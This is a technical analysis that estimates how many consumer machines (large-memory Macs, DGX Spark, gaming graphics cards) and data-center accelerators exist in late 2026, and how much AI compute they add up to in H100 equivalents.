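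The drawback is lower bandwidth. Apple's M5 Max, the chip in its top laptops, reads memory at 614 GB/s, which corresponds to a connection as wide as the RTX 5090's but with each line running at about a third of the speed. The slower memory is cheaper per gigabyte, so makers can fit more of it. An M5 Max machine can have 128 GB, four times as much as the RTX 5090. The M5 Ultra combines two M5 Max chips, reads memory at 1.2 TB/s and supports up to 512 GB (Apple, 2026).

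A sensible lower limit for this class is 96 GB of unified memory, which holds a 120-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form (60 GB) and leaves room for a long conversation. This excludes machines with Apple's M6, the chip in the 2026 Mac mini, which supports at most 32 GB of unified memory at 170 GB/s.

### A worked example with Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which it uses for each token. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives its size in a 4-bit format as about 493 GB.

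1. Bytes per parameter: 493 ÷ 816 = 0.60. This is more than half a byte because the format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision.
2. Bytes read per token: 42 billion × 0.60 = about 25 GB.
3. Speed limit: 1,200 ÷ 25.4 = 47 tokens a second.

A dense model of the same size would have to read all 493 GB for each token, which would limit it to 2.4 tokens a second. Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model that Apple also tested, has 128 billion parameters at one byte each, so its limit on the M5 Ultra is 9.4 tokens a second. Muse Spark Open is six times larger but could still generate tokens five times faster. Large unified memory suits models like Muse Spark Open because they need a lot of capacity and relatively little bandwidth.

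The 47 tokens a second is hypothetical for a single machine, though, because Muse Spark Open needs at least two. Its 493 GB of parameters leave too little memory for the system and intermediate results, even on a 512 GB Mac.

### The machines in late 2026

| Machine | Most memory | Bandwidth | Price | On sale since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | from $5,499; $10,799 with 256 GB; $22,299 with 512 GB | September 2026 |
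| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | from $2,499 | September 2026 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | about 6,000–7,000 with 128 GB | early 2026 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,999 with 64 GB | October 2025 |
| PCs with NVIDIA's RTX Spark | 128 GB | about 273 GB/s if it matches the DGX Spark | from $2,599 | October 2026 |
| PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | set by each PC maker | 2025 |

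The starting prices are for versions with less than the maximum memory, so they understate the price of a machine in this class. Fstoppers' *Apple's New Mac Studio Gets M5 Ultra, 512 GB of Memory* lists the two starting prices for the Mac Studio, and Miller (2026) gives the price with maximum memory in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

The M5 Ultra, which replaced the M3 Ultra, speeds up processing a prompt much more than writing a reply. A model can process many prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic speed limits this step. Apple added matrix units to the graphics processor and measured waits for the first token up to 4.6 times shorter. Writing the reply depends on memory bandwidth, which rose by about half, and Apple measured a gain of only 1.6 times. Peak power rose from about 200 to 300 watts, which any home can supply and which would be hard to notice on a household's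 electricity meter.

The programmer antirez reports 35 to 40 tokens a second from DeepSeek V4 Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, on a 128 GB MacBook Pro costing "6-7k". The model fits in memory only because antirez compresses it to about 2 bits per parameter, rather than the usual 4. The laptop processes prompts at around 500 tokens a second, so it would take about 100 seconds to read a 50,000-token document before starting to reply.

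NVIDIA's DGX Spark processes prompts much faster than it generates replies. *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (Blanchard and Burke, 2026) reports 3,600 tokens a second for prompts and about 59 for replies, both for models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. Under the bandwidth rule, the reply speed is too high for a dense model in that range. With 273 GB/s of bandwidth, the machine can read only 4.6 GB per token at that speed, but a dense 20-billion-parameter model takes up 10 GB in 4-bit form, so the figure must come from a mixture-of-experts model.

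The RTX Spark brings similar hardware to Windows PCs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* lists versions with 5,120 or 6,144 graphics cores and up to 128 GB of memory. The first laptops started shipping on October 16, according to Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, compared AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, which also had a maximum of 128 GB, with an NVIDIA machine and an M3 Ultra Mac. The Mac ran models fastest, as expected from its memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s.

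### Linking several machines

Owners can connect machines to run a model too large for any one of them, and can divide the work in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each machine runs some of the model's layers and passes the result to the next. The machines take turns when generating a single reply, so linking them adds memory but no speed. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer, and all the machines read their slices at the same time. This combines their memory bandwidth as well as their memory, but they have to exchange partial results within each layer.

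With the second method, Apple ran Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultra machines at just over 36 tokens a second, about a fifth of the 189 that their combined bandwidth would allow. Geerling had earlier reached a similar share of the limit on four M3 Ultra machines lent to him by Apple. He ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion per token and takes up more than 600 GB. AppleInsider gives its speed as 21.6 tokens a second on two machines and 28.3 on four, where the limit was roughly 170, so doubling the number of machines raised the speed by 31%.

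Most of the shortfall comes from communication and other overheads. Machines that split each layer typically exchange results twice per layer, or 120 times per token for a model with 60 layers. Geerling puts the delay over an ordinary Thunderbolt connection at 300 microseconds per exchange. The exchanges alone would take 36 milliseconds per token, limiting the cluster to under 28 tokens a second even if reading the memory took no time. Since late 2025, Macs have supported remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory without passing through its network software. RDMA cuts the delay to under 50 microseconds, or under 6 milliseconds per token. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2 went from 5 to 25 tokens a second with RDMA.

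An older test shows how much the type of model affects speed over slow connections. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* used eight Mac minis with 64 GB each. DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, generated 5.4 tokens a second. The dense models Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B generated 3.9 and 0.9 tokens a second, respectively.

Different machines can also split the work of running a model. In a setup Willison describes, a DGX Spark processed the prompt because it has about four times the arithmetic speed of an M3 Ultra. It then sent the key-value cache to the M3 Ultra Mac, which generated the reply because it has three times the Spark's memory bandwidth. The M5 Ultra's new matrix units remove much of the reason for splitting the work this way.

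These clusters stay small. Geerling could connect at most four Macs, and because he found no switches for Thunderbolt 5, each one needed a cable to every other. In practice the link carried 50 to 60 gigabits a second, or around 7 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s between H100s. Some runs crashed, though he was using prerelease software. Turning on RDMA requires holding down each Mac's power button and entering a command in recovery mode, so an attacker who broke into scattered Macs over the internet could not link them this way. The attacker could still use each machine separately, or use a cluster that its owner had already built.

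### Estimating how many exist

An estimate for Macs can start from analysts' counts. Gartner's figures imply that makers sold about 244 million PCs in 2024. Canalys classed 17% of the market as AI PCs and found that more than half of those were Macs, or at least 21 million. A round figure of 22 million Macs a year is close enough, because the share of Macs with large memory is far more uncertain.

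Apple doesn't disclose what share of its Macs have 96 GB or more of memory, but Mac revenue limits how large that share could be. The company reported about $34 billion from Macs in its 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $1,500 per machine. Macs with 96 GB or more cost at least $3,500 to $4,000 even before the 2026 price rises, and many cost much more. If they averaged $5,000 and made up a tenth of Mac revenue, Apple would have sold 680,000 of them, or 3% of its Macs. A tenth seems very high for such specialized machines, so 3% is used as the ceiling. The central value of 1% and the floor of 0.5% are guesses. At 1% of Macs sold and the same average price, these machines would make up about 3% of Mac revenue.

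NVIDIA's accounts allow a similar estimate for the DGX Spark. Sales in its professional graphics segment, which includes the machine, rose from $601 million to $760 million in the quarter it launched. If the whole increase came from DGX Sparks at about $4,000 each, NVIDIA sold 40,000. Other products surely contributed, which lowers the estimate, but NVIDIA also supplies the main components to companies such as Dell, which sell their own versions, and it earns less on each of those, which raises the estimate. At a steady 40,000 a quarter, the total would reach about 180,000 machines by late 2026.

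AMD's chips appear in products from many smaller makers, often with less than 96 GB of memory, and there is no comparable figure for them. The AMD row in the table is only an assumption that AMD machines sell on the same scale as NVIDIA's.

| Machines with at least 96 GB in use, late 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macs (four years' sales, at 0.5%, 1% and 3%) | 0.44 million | 0.88 million | 2.6 million |
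| DGX Spark, its partner versions and RTX Spark PCs | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | 0.5 million |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max PCs | 0.05 million | 0.2 million | 0.5 million |
| Total | 0.6 million | 1.3 million | 3.6 million |

The highest total is six times the lowest, and about 70% of that spread comes from not knowing what share of Mac buyers choose large memory. A sample of real machines would narrow the spread. Developers of popular programs for running local models could publish how much memory their users' machines have, although those users probably have more than the average buyer.

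Some published figures for this class can be mistaken for counts. Blanchard and Burke's "86-million-home install base" for home AI machines modeled on the DGX Spark describes a scenario in which every single-family home in the United States has one. They consider it too early for such products to enter the mass market.

Converting the count into H100e requires an average speed per machine. By Willison's figures, the M3 Ultra performs 26 trillion operations a second, or 0.026 of an H100's 16-bit rate. Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak AI compute, which would make it about 0.12, close to the DGX Spark's 0.13. Most machines in use are older Macs, so 0.05 is a reasonable average, and 1.3 million machines come to about 65,000 H100e. This is around half a percent of the peak total for phones. For large models, however, these machines rank ahead of phones, because all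 of them can load a 60 GB model and none of the billion phones can. They also look stronger on bandwidth than on compute, since at an average of 450 GB/s each, they have as much combined bandwidth as 175,000 H100s.

### Higher prices in 2026

During the memory shortage, Apple lowered the maximum memory available on its largest desktop and later restored it at a much higher price. The table is based on TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

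| Date | Most memory available on an Ultra Mac Studio | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 512 GB | M3 Ultra launches; the 512 GB version costs $9,499 |
| March 2026 | 256 GB | Apple withdraws the 512 GB option and raises the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000 |
| May 2026 | 96 GB | Apple withdraws the 256 GB option |
| June 2026 | 96 GB | The base price rises by $1,300 to $5,299 |
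| September 2026 | 256 GB | M5 Ultra goes on sale |
| October 2026 | 512 GB | The 512 GB version returns at $22,299 |

Upgrading from 96 to 512 GB cost $9.62 per extra gigabyte in 2025 and $37.26 in October 2026, 3.9 times as much. TechRadar compares this with IDC figures that put memory costs up roughly 350% in a year, so Apple may be passing on its costs. At the October 2026 prices, each extra gigabyte cost $25 between 96 and 256 GB and $45 between 256 and 512 GB.

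This makes clusters of smaller machines more attractive. Two 256 GB Macs cost $701 less than one with 512 GB (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*), and together they have twice the processors and bandwidth. Meta's instructions for Muse Spark Open allow either two 512 GB Macs, for $44,598, or four 256 GB ones, for $43,196. But clusters have also become much more expensive. Geerling's four machines, with 1.5 TB of memory in total, cost just under $40,000 in 2025. Four M5 Ultra machines with the same total memory and smaller drives cost at least $66,000.

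NVIDIA responded to the shortage by offering a DGX Spark with less memory. The 128 GB version cost $4,500 in Blanchard and Burke's June report. In October NVIDIA introduced an otherwise identical 64 GB version at $4,999, according to Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, so buyers now pay $499 more for half the memory. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, presents the new version as NVIDIA's way of offering a more affordable option. The 64 GB version falls below the 96 GB limit. A 120-billion-parameter model would take up 60 GB, leaving almost nothing for the operating system and the conversation. Total DGX Spark sales could therefore rise while the number of machines able to run such a model stays flat.

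### Is the class growing?

The number of machines is probably growing. Even if sales of large-memory Macs only replaced retired ones, new NVIDIA and AMD machines would have raised the central estimate from about 1.0 million at the end of 2025 to 1.3 million a year later. There are also signs of demand. Blanchard and Burke note that the Mac mini has repeatedly sold out and think buyers increasingly want it for local AI. Chen (2026), in *Memory crunch deepens PC slump*, describes Apple and NVIDIA as rare bright spots in a weak PC market. Model developers have begun to design for such hardware. Meta built Muse Glimmer 30B as an agent that runs locally all the time, and Morishige (2026), in *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, tested it on a single machine. None of this evidence covers buyers of 96 GB or more separately, and the higher prices will have deterred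 some of them.

Buying makes strong financial sense mainly for heavy users. Blanchard and Burke cite a calculation that a $4,500 DGX Spark pays for itself in about a month, compared with renting an H100 at $6 an hour. Breaking even takes 750 hours of use, so the machine would have to run day and night to reach that point in a month. At eight hours a day it would take about three months, and at the 2.5 minutes a day that Blanchard and Burke assume for an ordinary household, about 50 years.

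Memory per machine has not grown. The 512 GB maximum is the same as in March 2025 but costs 2.3 times as much, and NVIDIA's cheapest option has half the memory it had a year ago. The average machine sold in late 2026 may well have less memory than the average one sold in 2025. Speed has improved, and Apple's top desktop now has 50% more bandwidth and can do several times as much arithmetic per second. The safest assumption for a projection is that the number of machines rises by about a quarter a year, while memory per machine stays flat until memory prices fall.

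## Counting gaming graphics cards

Gaming cards are far faster than phones and far more common than desktops with large unified memory. About 200 million are in use in late 2026. Their combined peak compute is about 18 million H100e, roughly the same as a billion phones, but only one card in twenty has 24 GB of memory or more. Analysts publish card sales every quarter, so this count starts from better data than the count of large-memory Macs. The main uncertainties are how long cards last and which models people own.

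### From cards sold to cards in use

Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, counts add-in boards, which are the separate graphics cards in desktop PCs. Its count excludes graphics chips built into laptops. The table gives the firm's shipment figures in millions.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 8.8 (assumed) | 35 |
| 2025 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 44 |
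| 2026 | 11.4 | 12.5 | | | 24 in half a year |

TechPowerUp (2024) reported shipments for the first two quarters of 2024, and I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) reported the third. The fourth-quarter figure is the average of the other three. The 2025 figures come from I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025), Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) and a later I-Connect007 report. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) gives the latest quarter. The figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 are calculated from the growth rates reported for the quarters after them.

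There is little evidence on how long cards last. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) assumed an average of six years, based on anecdotes, and called its lifespan estimates highly speculative. Peddie's forecast implies a shorter life. It projects that the market will shrink by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2030, with 193 million cards in use at the end of that period. If the decline refers to annual sales, makers would sell about 205 million cards from 2026 through 2030, and the 193 million in use would equal the last 4.7 years of sales.

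About 187 million cards would be in use at the end of 2026 if cards last 4.7 years, and 232 million if they last six. Both estimates assume that sales in the second half of 2026 match the first half, and that sales from 2021 to 2023 ran at the 2024 rate. The round figure of 200 million lies between the two estimates.

Peddie's forecasts have changed too much to give a reliable count of gaming graphics cards. In December 2024 the firm expected 119 million cards to be in use by 2028, and nine months later it raised that forecast to 163 million.

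### What the Steam survey can and can't show

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month and publishes each model's share. August 2026 is a good month to use because large swings distorted several other months. TweakTown's *Radeon RX 9070 XT is now AMD's most popular GPU* (2026) lists the 30 most common separate graphics chips that month, which together were in 60% of surveyed systems. Of that 60%, desktop models made up 49 percentage points and laptop models 11.

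The list helps to check the size of the installed base. Current-generation cards, which went on sale in 2025, make up about 31% of desktop cards, or 62 million if 200 million are in use. This is consistent with shipments of about 76 million cards between January 2025 and August 2026, which included many older models. If 250 million cards were in use, nearly every card shipped in that period would have had to be a current-generation model. Some cards also stay in use for a long time. The GTX 1060, which NVIDIA launched in 2016, is still more common than the RTX 3080 from 2020.

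The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and the mix of countries changes from month to month. Wccftech's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* reports that the card rose from 2.87% to 9.42% of systems in one month. If 200 million desktop cards correspond to about 52% of systems, each percentage point represents 3.9 million cards. The jump would mean 25 million new RTX 5070s, twice as many cards as makers ship in a quarter across all models. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the RTX 5070 led in February and September, both times during a surge in users whose language was Simplified Chinese.

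September's surge was smaller, with the card rising 2.30 points to 5.86% (Schroth, 2026, *September Steam Survey*). It had lost the lead again by October, and *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) also attributes that change to regional participation. A growth rate calculated from two single months can reflect almost entirely a change in who answered the survey.

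Steam's separate table of graphics memory looks like the obvious source for memory tiers, but it is less reliable than the list of models:

| Graphics memory | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | about 17% |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The July figures come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), and the November figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Owners can't have replaced that many cards in four months. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, says November's swings look more like a sampling error or a change in detection. TechPowerUp found no matching movement among the individual models.

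The rise before July was also suspicious. According to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026), only 6.8% of systems had 16 GB in August 2025. A year later, in the August 2026 list, cards sold only with 16 GB account for 5.0% of systems, and adding every card that has a 16 GB version raises this to only 10.7%. HotHardware also suspected a quirk in the survey, because cheaper cards with less memory dominate the list.

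Part of the explanation is that the memory table includes graphics built into the main processor, which borrows ordinary memory. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) attributes some of the rise to better reporting of AMD's Radeon chips. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve admitted misreading the memory of some cards. For machines with several graphics chips, Valve now records only the one with the most memory, so a machine with four cards for AI work counts as having one.

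### Cards by memory and total speed

This count groups the desktop models in the August list by memory. Three models come in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions, which Steam doesn't list separately. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) notes this for two of the three. The simplest assumption is an even split between the two versions of each model.

No card with 24 or 32 GB reached the top 30, so their shares are estimated from other figures. November's memory table gives 2.3% for 24 GB, reduced here to 2% to allow for built-in graphics. For 32 GB, Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) puts the RTX 5090 at 0.60% in December 2025. That figure was probably inflated, since the card's share was 0.38% in November, but sales since December should have made up the difference.

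The average speeds in the table are the models' rated dense 8-bit speeds, weighted by each model's share. Older GTX cards count as zero because they have no matrix units.

| Memory | Share of Steam systems | Cards in use | Average speed (trillion 8-bit operations/s) | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB or less | 9.1% | 35 million | 20 | 0.4 million |
| 8 GB | 18.7% | 73 million | 130 | 4.8 million |
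| 10 or 12 GB | 13.3% | 51 million | 210 | 5.4 million |
| 16 GB | 7.9% | 30 million | 320 | 4.9 million |
| 24 GB | 2.0% | 8 million | 450 | 1.8 million |
| 32 GB | 0.6% | 2.3 million | 838 | 1.0 million |
| All | 51.6% | about 200 million | 181 | about 18 million |

For the 16 GB row, the calculation is 30 million × 320 ÷ 1,979 = 4.9 million H100e. The average card runs at 181 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of the RTX 5090's 838.

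If only 119 million cards were in use, the number Peddie's firm once forecast for 2028, the total would be 11 million H100e. With 232 million cards, it would be 21 million H100e. For training, the total is about half as large, or 9 million H100e, because NVIDIA's gaming cards run at half speed when they add numbers in 32-bit precision.

Steam's list also includes five laptop chips, which represent about 43 million gaming laptops at 3.9 million machines per percentage point. These chips average roughly 120 trillion operations a second, which adds 2.6 million H100e and brings the total to about 21 million. None of them has more than 8 GB of memory.

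Steam users probably own better cards than other people, since a card in an office PC often only has to drive several screens. If so, the table overstates the upper tiers, and the figure of 8 million cards with 24 GB is the most likely to be too high. The survey also misses buyers who use their cards only for AI. They tend to choose cards with a lot of memory, but there are surely fewer of these buyers than office PCs.

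About 10 million gaming graphics cards have at least 24 GB of memory, enough for a 32-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form and a long conversation. That is about eight times the number of desktops and laptops with 96 GB of unified memory. Of these cards, only the 2.3 million RTX 5090s could hold a dense 70-billion-parameter model, and only at 3 bits per parameter, while all 1.3 million of those desktops and laptops can hold it at 4 bits or more.

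### Starting from revenue instead

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the total from the other direction in 2023. For each year, it multiplied three numbers:

computing capacity = money spent on GPUs × speed per dollar × share of those GPUs still working

Adding up the years gave 3.95 × 10²¹ operations a second for all GPUs. Google's TPUs added less than 1%, bringing the total to 3.98 × 10²¹. The low estimate was 1.41 × 10²¹, assuming GPUs last three years on average, and the high estimate was 7.77 × 10²¹, assuming every GPU made since 2010 was still in use. In December 2024, AI Impacts added that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably based on the maximum.

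The result describes early 2023 and mixes gaming cards with data-center chips. It is unclear whether it also includes the graphics processors in Apple devices, because the consulting firms that supplied the revenue figures kept their methods behind a paywall. AI Impacts checked the total against PaLM, a large Google language model, whose training would have used about 0.01% of that total. It found this share plausible, but a total several times larger or smaller would also have passed the check.

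AI Impacts counted ordinary 32-bit operations, so converting its estimate to H100e gives different results depending on the precision used. Dividing 3.95 × 10²¹ by the H100's 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second gives 59 million H100e. NVIDIA's RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards perform eight dense 8-bit operations in their matrix units for each 32-bit operation, while the H100 performs about 30. Converting the estimate to 8-bit first, at the gaming cards' ratio, gives 16 million H100e. The 200 million cards in use in 2026 total about 4.5 × 10²¹ 32-bit operations per second. That is close to the 2023 estimate, but the two calculations cover different sets of chips, so they do not show how much the total grew.

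The revenue method works better for a single quarter. Peddie valued the 12.0 million cards of the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or $733 each. An RTX 5070 performs 247 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a list price of $550, or 0.45 trillion per dollar. At that rate, $8.8 billion buys 2.0 million H100e. The bottom-up method gives a similar total of 1.7 million H100e, since current-generation cards on Steam average about 287 trillion operations a second. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Tops Modern GPUs In Steam Survey* puts NVIDIA's gaming revenue at almost $4.3 billion in a mid-2025 quarter. That is compatible with the $8.8 billion because NVIDIA mostly sells chips to the companies that make the finished cards.

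### Three generations compared

The table compares the top card and a popular mid-range card from each of NVIDIA's last three generations. The specifications are NVIDIA's, and launch prices are rounded.

| Card | Launch | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 285 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | $1,500 | 350 W |
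| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 661 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,600 | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 838 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $2,000 | 575 W |
| *Growth per year* | | 28% | 7% | 16% | 7% | 12% |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | 163 | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | $500 | 220 W |
| RTX 4070 | April 2023 | 233 | 12 GB | 504 GB/s | $600 | 200 W |
| RTX 5070 | March 2025 | 247 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | $550 | 250 W |
| *Growth per year* | | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

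A change of number format inflates the latest advertised gain for mid-range cards, as it does for the top cards. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4070 at 466 TOPS and the RTX 5070 at 988, an increase of 112%, but the gain is only 6% when both are measured in the same format.

Most of the top card's speed gain came in one step, from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 has 56% more matrix units and runs them at a 49% higher clock speed, which together make it 2.3 times as fast. The RTX 5090 has 33% more units than the RTX 4090 and runs them at a slightly lower clock speed. It also draws 28% more power, so its 8-bit speed per watt is about the same as the RTX 4090's.

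Memory on gaming graphics cards has grown slowly, and top cards offer no more memory per dollar than before. The RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090 both cost about $62 per gigabyte at launch. Mid-range cards went from 8 to 12 GB in 2023 and then stayed there. Bandwidth improved more in the latest generation than in the one before.

The total computing power of installed cards can grow faster than the speed of new cards, because a new card typically replaces a very old one. If makers sell 48 million cards in 2026 at an average of 250 trillion operations a second, allowing for older models still on sale, they add about 6 million H100e. Retired cards might remove 1 million. The total would then grow from about 13 to 18 million H100e during the year, or close to 40%. That pace can't last without faster cards. If today's mix of current-generation cards replaced all 200 million installed cards, the total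 would level off at 29 million H100e.

### A late next generation

Neither NVIDIA nor AMD has given a launch date for its next gaming generation. Judd says the RTX 50 Super, an expected update to the current cards, has apparently been canceled. In 2025, the Super versions were rumored to have 18 to 24 GB of memory, 50% more than the cards they would have replaced. The cancellation therefore probably limits the pool's memory more than its speed.

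Reports about the next generation's release date and memory are rumors. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, attributes the 2028 date to a leaker. Silva, in *Leaker claims next-gen gaming GPUs delayed to 2028*, reports the same delay for AMD's RDNA 5 cards, except for one AMD chip, code-named AT2, that may arrive in 2027. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* attributes the delay to the greater profit from AI and describes its source, who posts as Kepler_L2, as generally reliable. Silva relies on the same source, so these two articles count as one piece of evidence. A 2028 launch would follow the longest gap between generations in 20 years, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028*.

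The top speed of gaming cards grew 28% a year from the launch of the RTX 3090 to that of the RTX 5090 in January 2025. Because of the delay, the RTX 5090 was still the fastest gaming card in December 2026, and the growth rate measured to that date is 19% a year. A projection for 2027 should assume no increase in the speed or memory of new NVIDIA models.

Supply is harder to judge. In December 2025, the trade press reported a rumor that NVIDIA would cut production of its gaming cards by 30–40% in the first half of 2026 because memory was scarce. But shipments from all makers in that half were about 15% higher than in the first half of 2025. Cards already in warehouses may have hidden a cut, but NVIDIA dominates the market, so a cut of that size should have been visible in the total. Peddie's theory is that buyers rushed to get cards before prices rose further. If so, some of the sales in early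 2026 replaced later ones.

Scarce memory has changed which cards are on sale. Wccftech reports that NVIDIA is prioritizing the 8 GB RTX 5060, and tbreak notes that NVIDIA brought back the 12 GB RTX 3060, a card from two generations earlier. Murtaza (2026) reports in *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* that the RTX 5070 was selling far above its list price in October. Card sales could therefore hold up while the average memory of a new card falls.

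### Why consoles stay out

The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X each have an AMD graphics processor and 16 GB of memory, much like a mid-range gaming PC, and could run a small language model. Sony alone has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s. But a console runs only software digitally signed by its maker, so an owner can't install an open-weight model and give it full use of the graphics processor. An intruder would face the same barrier. Microsoft lets owners switch an Xbox into a developer mode that runs their own programs, though with limited access to the hardware. Sony or Microsoft could add a great deal of compute to the pool with a software update, but until then most consoles count as zero. Valve's Steam Machine looks like a console but runs Linux and lets its owner install anything, so it belongs with the gaming PCs.

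## Measuring the growth of data-center capacity

Data-center accelerators can be counted mostly from the accounts of the few companies that sell them, whereas counting gaming cards requires a survey of their owners. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the total will reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, of which perhaps 41 million will be running. The better-known growth figure of 3.3-fold a year covers a longer period that includes an exceptional surge in 2023.

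### From revenue to chips

Data centers have brought in close to 90% of NVIDIA's revenue in recent years. Of that, 80–85% pays for computing hardware and the rest for cables, switches and other networking. Epoch AI takes the computing part and divides it among chip models, mostly by following what NVIDIA's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. The quarter from November 2024 to January 2025 shows the method at work on Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100:

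1. NVIDIA reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue.
2. Epoch AI puts the price at $33,000 to $42,000 a chip. At $37,000, the revenue corresponds to 297,000 chips.
3. Each chip equals 2.53 H100e, which gives 0.75 million H100e.
4. Two of the three months fall in 2024, so about 198,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's data list 201,000.

Any error in the price causes an error in the chip count. The same revenue corresponds to 333,000 chips at the low end of the price range and 262,000 at the high end.

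NVIDIA's shipment figures provide one good check on the results. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell chip is so much faster, the net effect of the two errors would be to make the model's total too low by about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

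Other makers disclose less, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each.

| Maker | Starting point | Conversion to chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and has it made, minus sales to other customers | Divide by production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin | Price estimates for the TPU v7 run from $8,000 to $13,000 |
| AMD | Data-center revenue, which includes ordinary server processors | Estimate the AI share, then divide by price | AMD rarely discloses the AI share |
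| Amazon | Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | None needed | Estimates of older chips run from 200,000 to 1 million |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' counts | Choose a central value | Counts for 2025 run from 200,000 to about 800,000 |

Most of the 90% intervals for a single chip model in a single quarter extend about 1.5-fold above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its NVIDIA figures and the least in its Amazon figures. For the third quarter of 2025, the range is 461,000 to 638,000 units for NVIDIA's well-documented B300 and proportionally wider, at 24,000 to 78,000, for the new TPU v7.

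Revisions can exceed these ranges. In March 2026, after Amazon published its figure, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%, mainly because it now believed that Google had switched to faster models sooner. The two revisions each moved the world total by roughly 0.7 million H100e, in opposite directions, so the total is more stable than the estimates for individual chip types. The total is probably a little low because it leaves out smaller programs such as Meta's and Microsoft's own chips. Epoch AI thinks chips from all the missing makers account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

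### Does 3.3 describe sales or the total stock?

Epoch AI's growth figure describes quarterly sales, although its phrase "total available computing capacity" suggests the installed stock. According to the method section, the trend line is fitted to the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) sold in each quarter. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, and at the central value quarterly sales double every seven months.

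Adding up the quarters in the January 2026 data shows how the two measures differ. The 2025 row uses Epoch AI's later total of about 20 million.

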